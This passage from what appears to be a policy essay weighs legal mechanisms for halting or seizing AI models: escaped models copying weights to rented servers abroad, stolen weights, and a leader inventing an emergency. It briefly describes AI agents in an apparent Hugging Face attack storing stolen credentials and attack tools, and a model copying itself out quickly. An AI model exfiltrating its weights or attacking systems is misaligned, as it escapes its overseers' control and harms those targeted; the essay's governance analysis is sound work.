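If a model copied its weights to rented computers in several countries, an order to its developer would not stop those copies. The order would have to reach the companies hosting them. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were apparently still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them itself, but their agents had also used an outside account to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

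This calls for a broader stop rather than a quicker takeover. Seizing the developer would not recover any copies, although its engineers would probably be the best people to recognize the model's behavior. But an order that applied wherever the model might be running would be easy to abuse. An official could shut down a newspaper's servers by claiming they held a copy. Each order to a host should name the machines or accounts involved and lapse within hours unless a keyholder has seen the evidence.

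Even the fastest order might come too late to stop a model from escaping, since a large model can be copied in less than half an hour. A government would have to rely mainly on security measures already in place, and on help from other countries afterwards.

### A stolen model

If foreign spies steal a model, stopping the developer's own copy could make things worse, because defenders would lose one of their best tools while the thieves kept running their copy. Hugging Face had a small version of this problem during its investigation. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers instead.

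After a model is stolen, the urgent jobs are closing the security hole and finding the flaws that the model could exploit. The first order should require the developer to disconnect the affected systems, preserve evidence and suspend the access of anyone under suspicion. If the company refused to help find the flaws, a judge could order it to run the model on a short list of defensive tasks. The design needs this addition because the power to halt work would not be enough to get the flaws found.

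The best argument for taking control is that spies may have infiltrated the developer so thoroughly that nobody there can be trusted with the weights. The government might have secret evidence of this. But locking the weights where they are would keep them from the spies for a few days, while a judge heard the evidence and the legislature prepared to vote.

### A leader who manufactures urgency

Suppose a president announces at 11 p.m. that a model will shut down the power grid at midnight and that there is no time for a hearing. Under the two-stage design, he can have the model stopped at once, but he then has to explain why he still needs the weights before morning. He may have a good answer if the emergency is real, such as an attack already under way that only this model can help repel. If he invented it, stopping the model has already given him what he said he needed, so the threat he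 announced no longer justifies taking the weights.

He could keep trying, though. If he tried to take control every month and each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, he would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The law should therefore bar a second attempt on the same facts. He could also try to get all three institutions to rely on his briefing, so the technical body needs its own access to the model and the judge needs the developer's logs.

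The design is weaker against a leader who wants only the stop. He could switch off a critic's models for the last two weeks of an election campaign, or stop every developer except one that supports him. Supermajority requirements like those in Ackerman's plan would not help if the legislature votes only on control. Requiring three keyholders to agree unanimously would catch more of these pretexts, but it would also block more stops in real emergencies, at the stage where delay is most dangerous. The law could require compensation for a stop that had no reasonable basis. That might deter a government that cares about its budget, but it would do little to deter a leader who expects the stop to win him an election.
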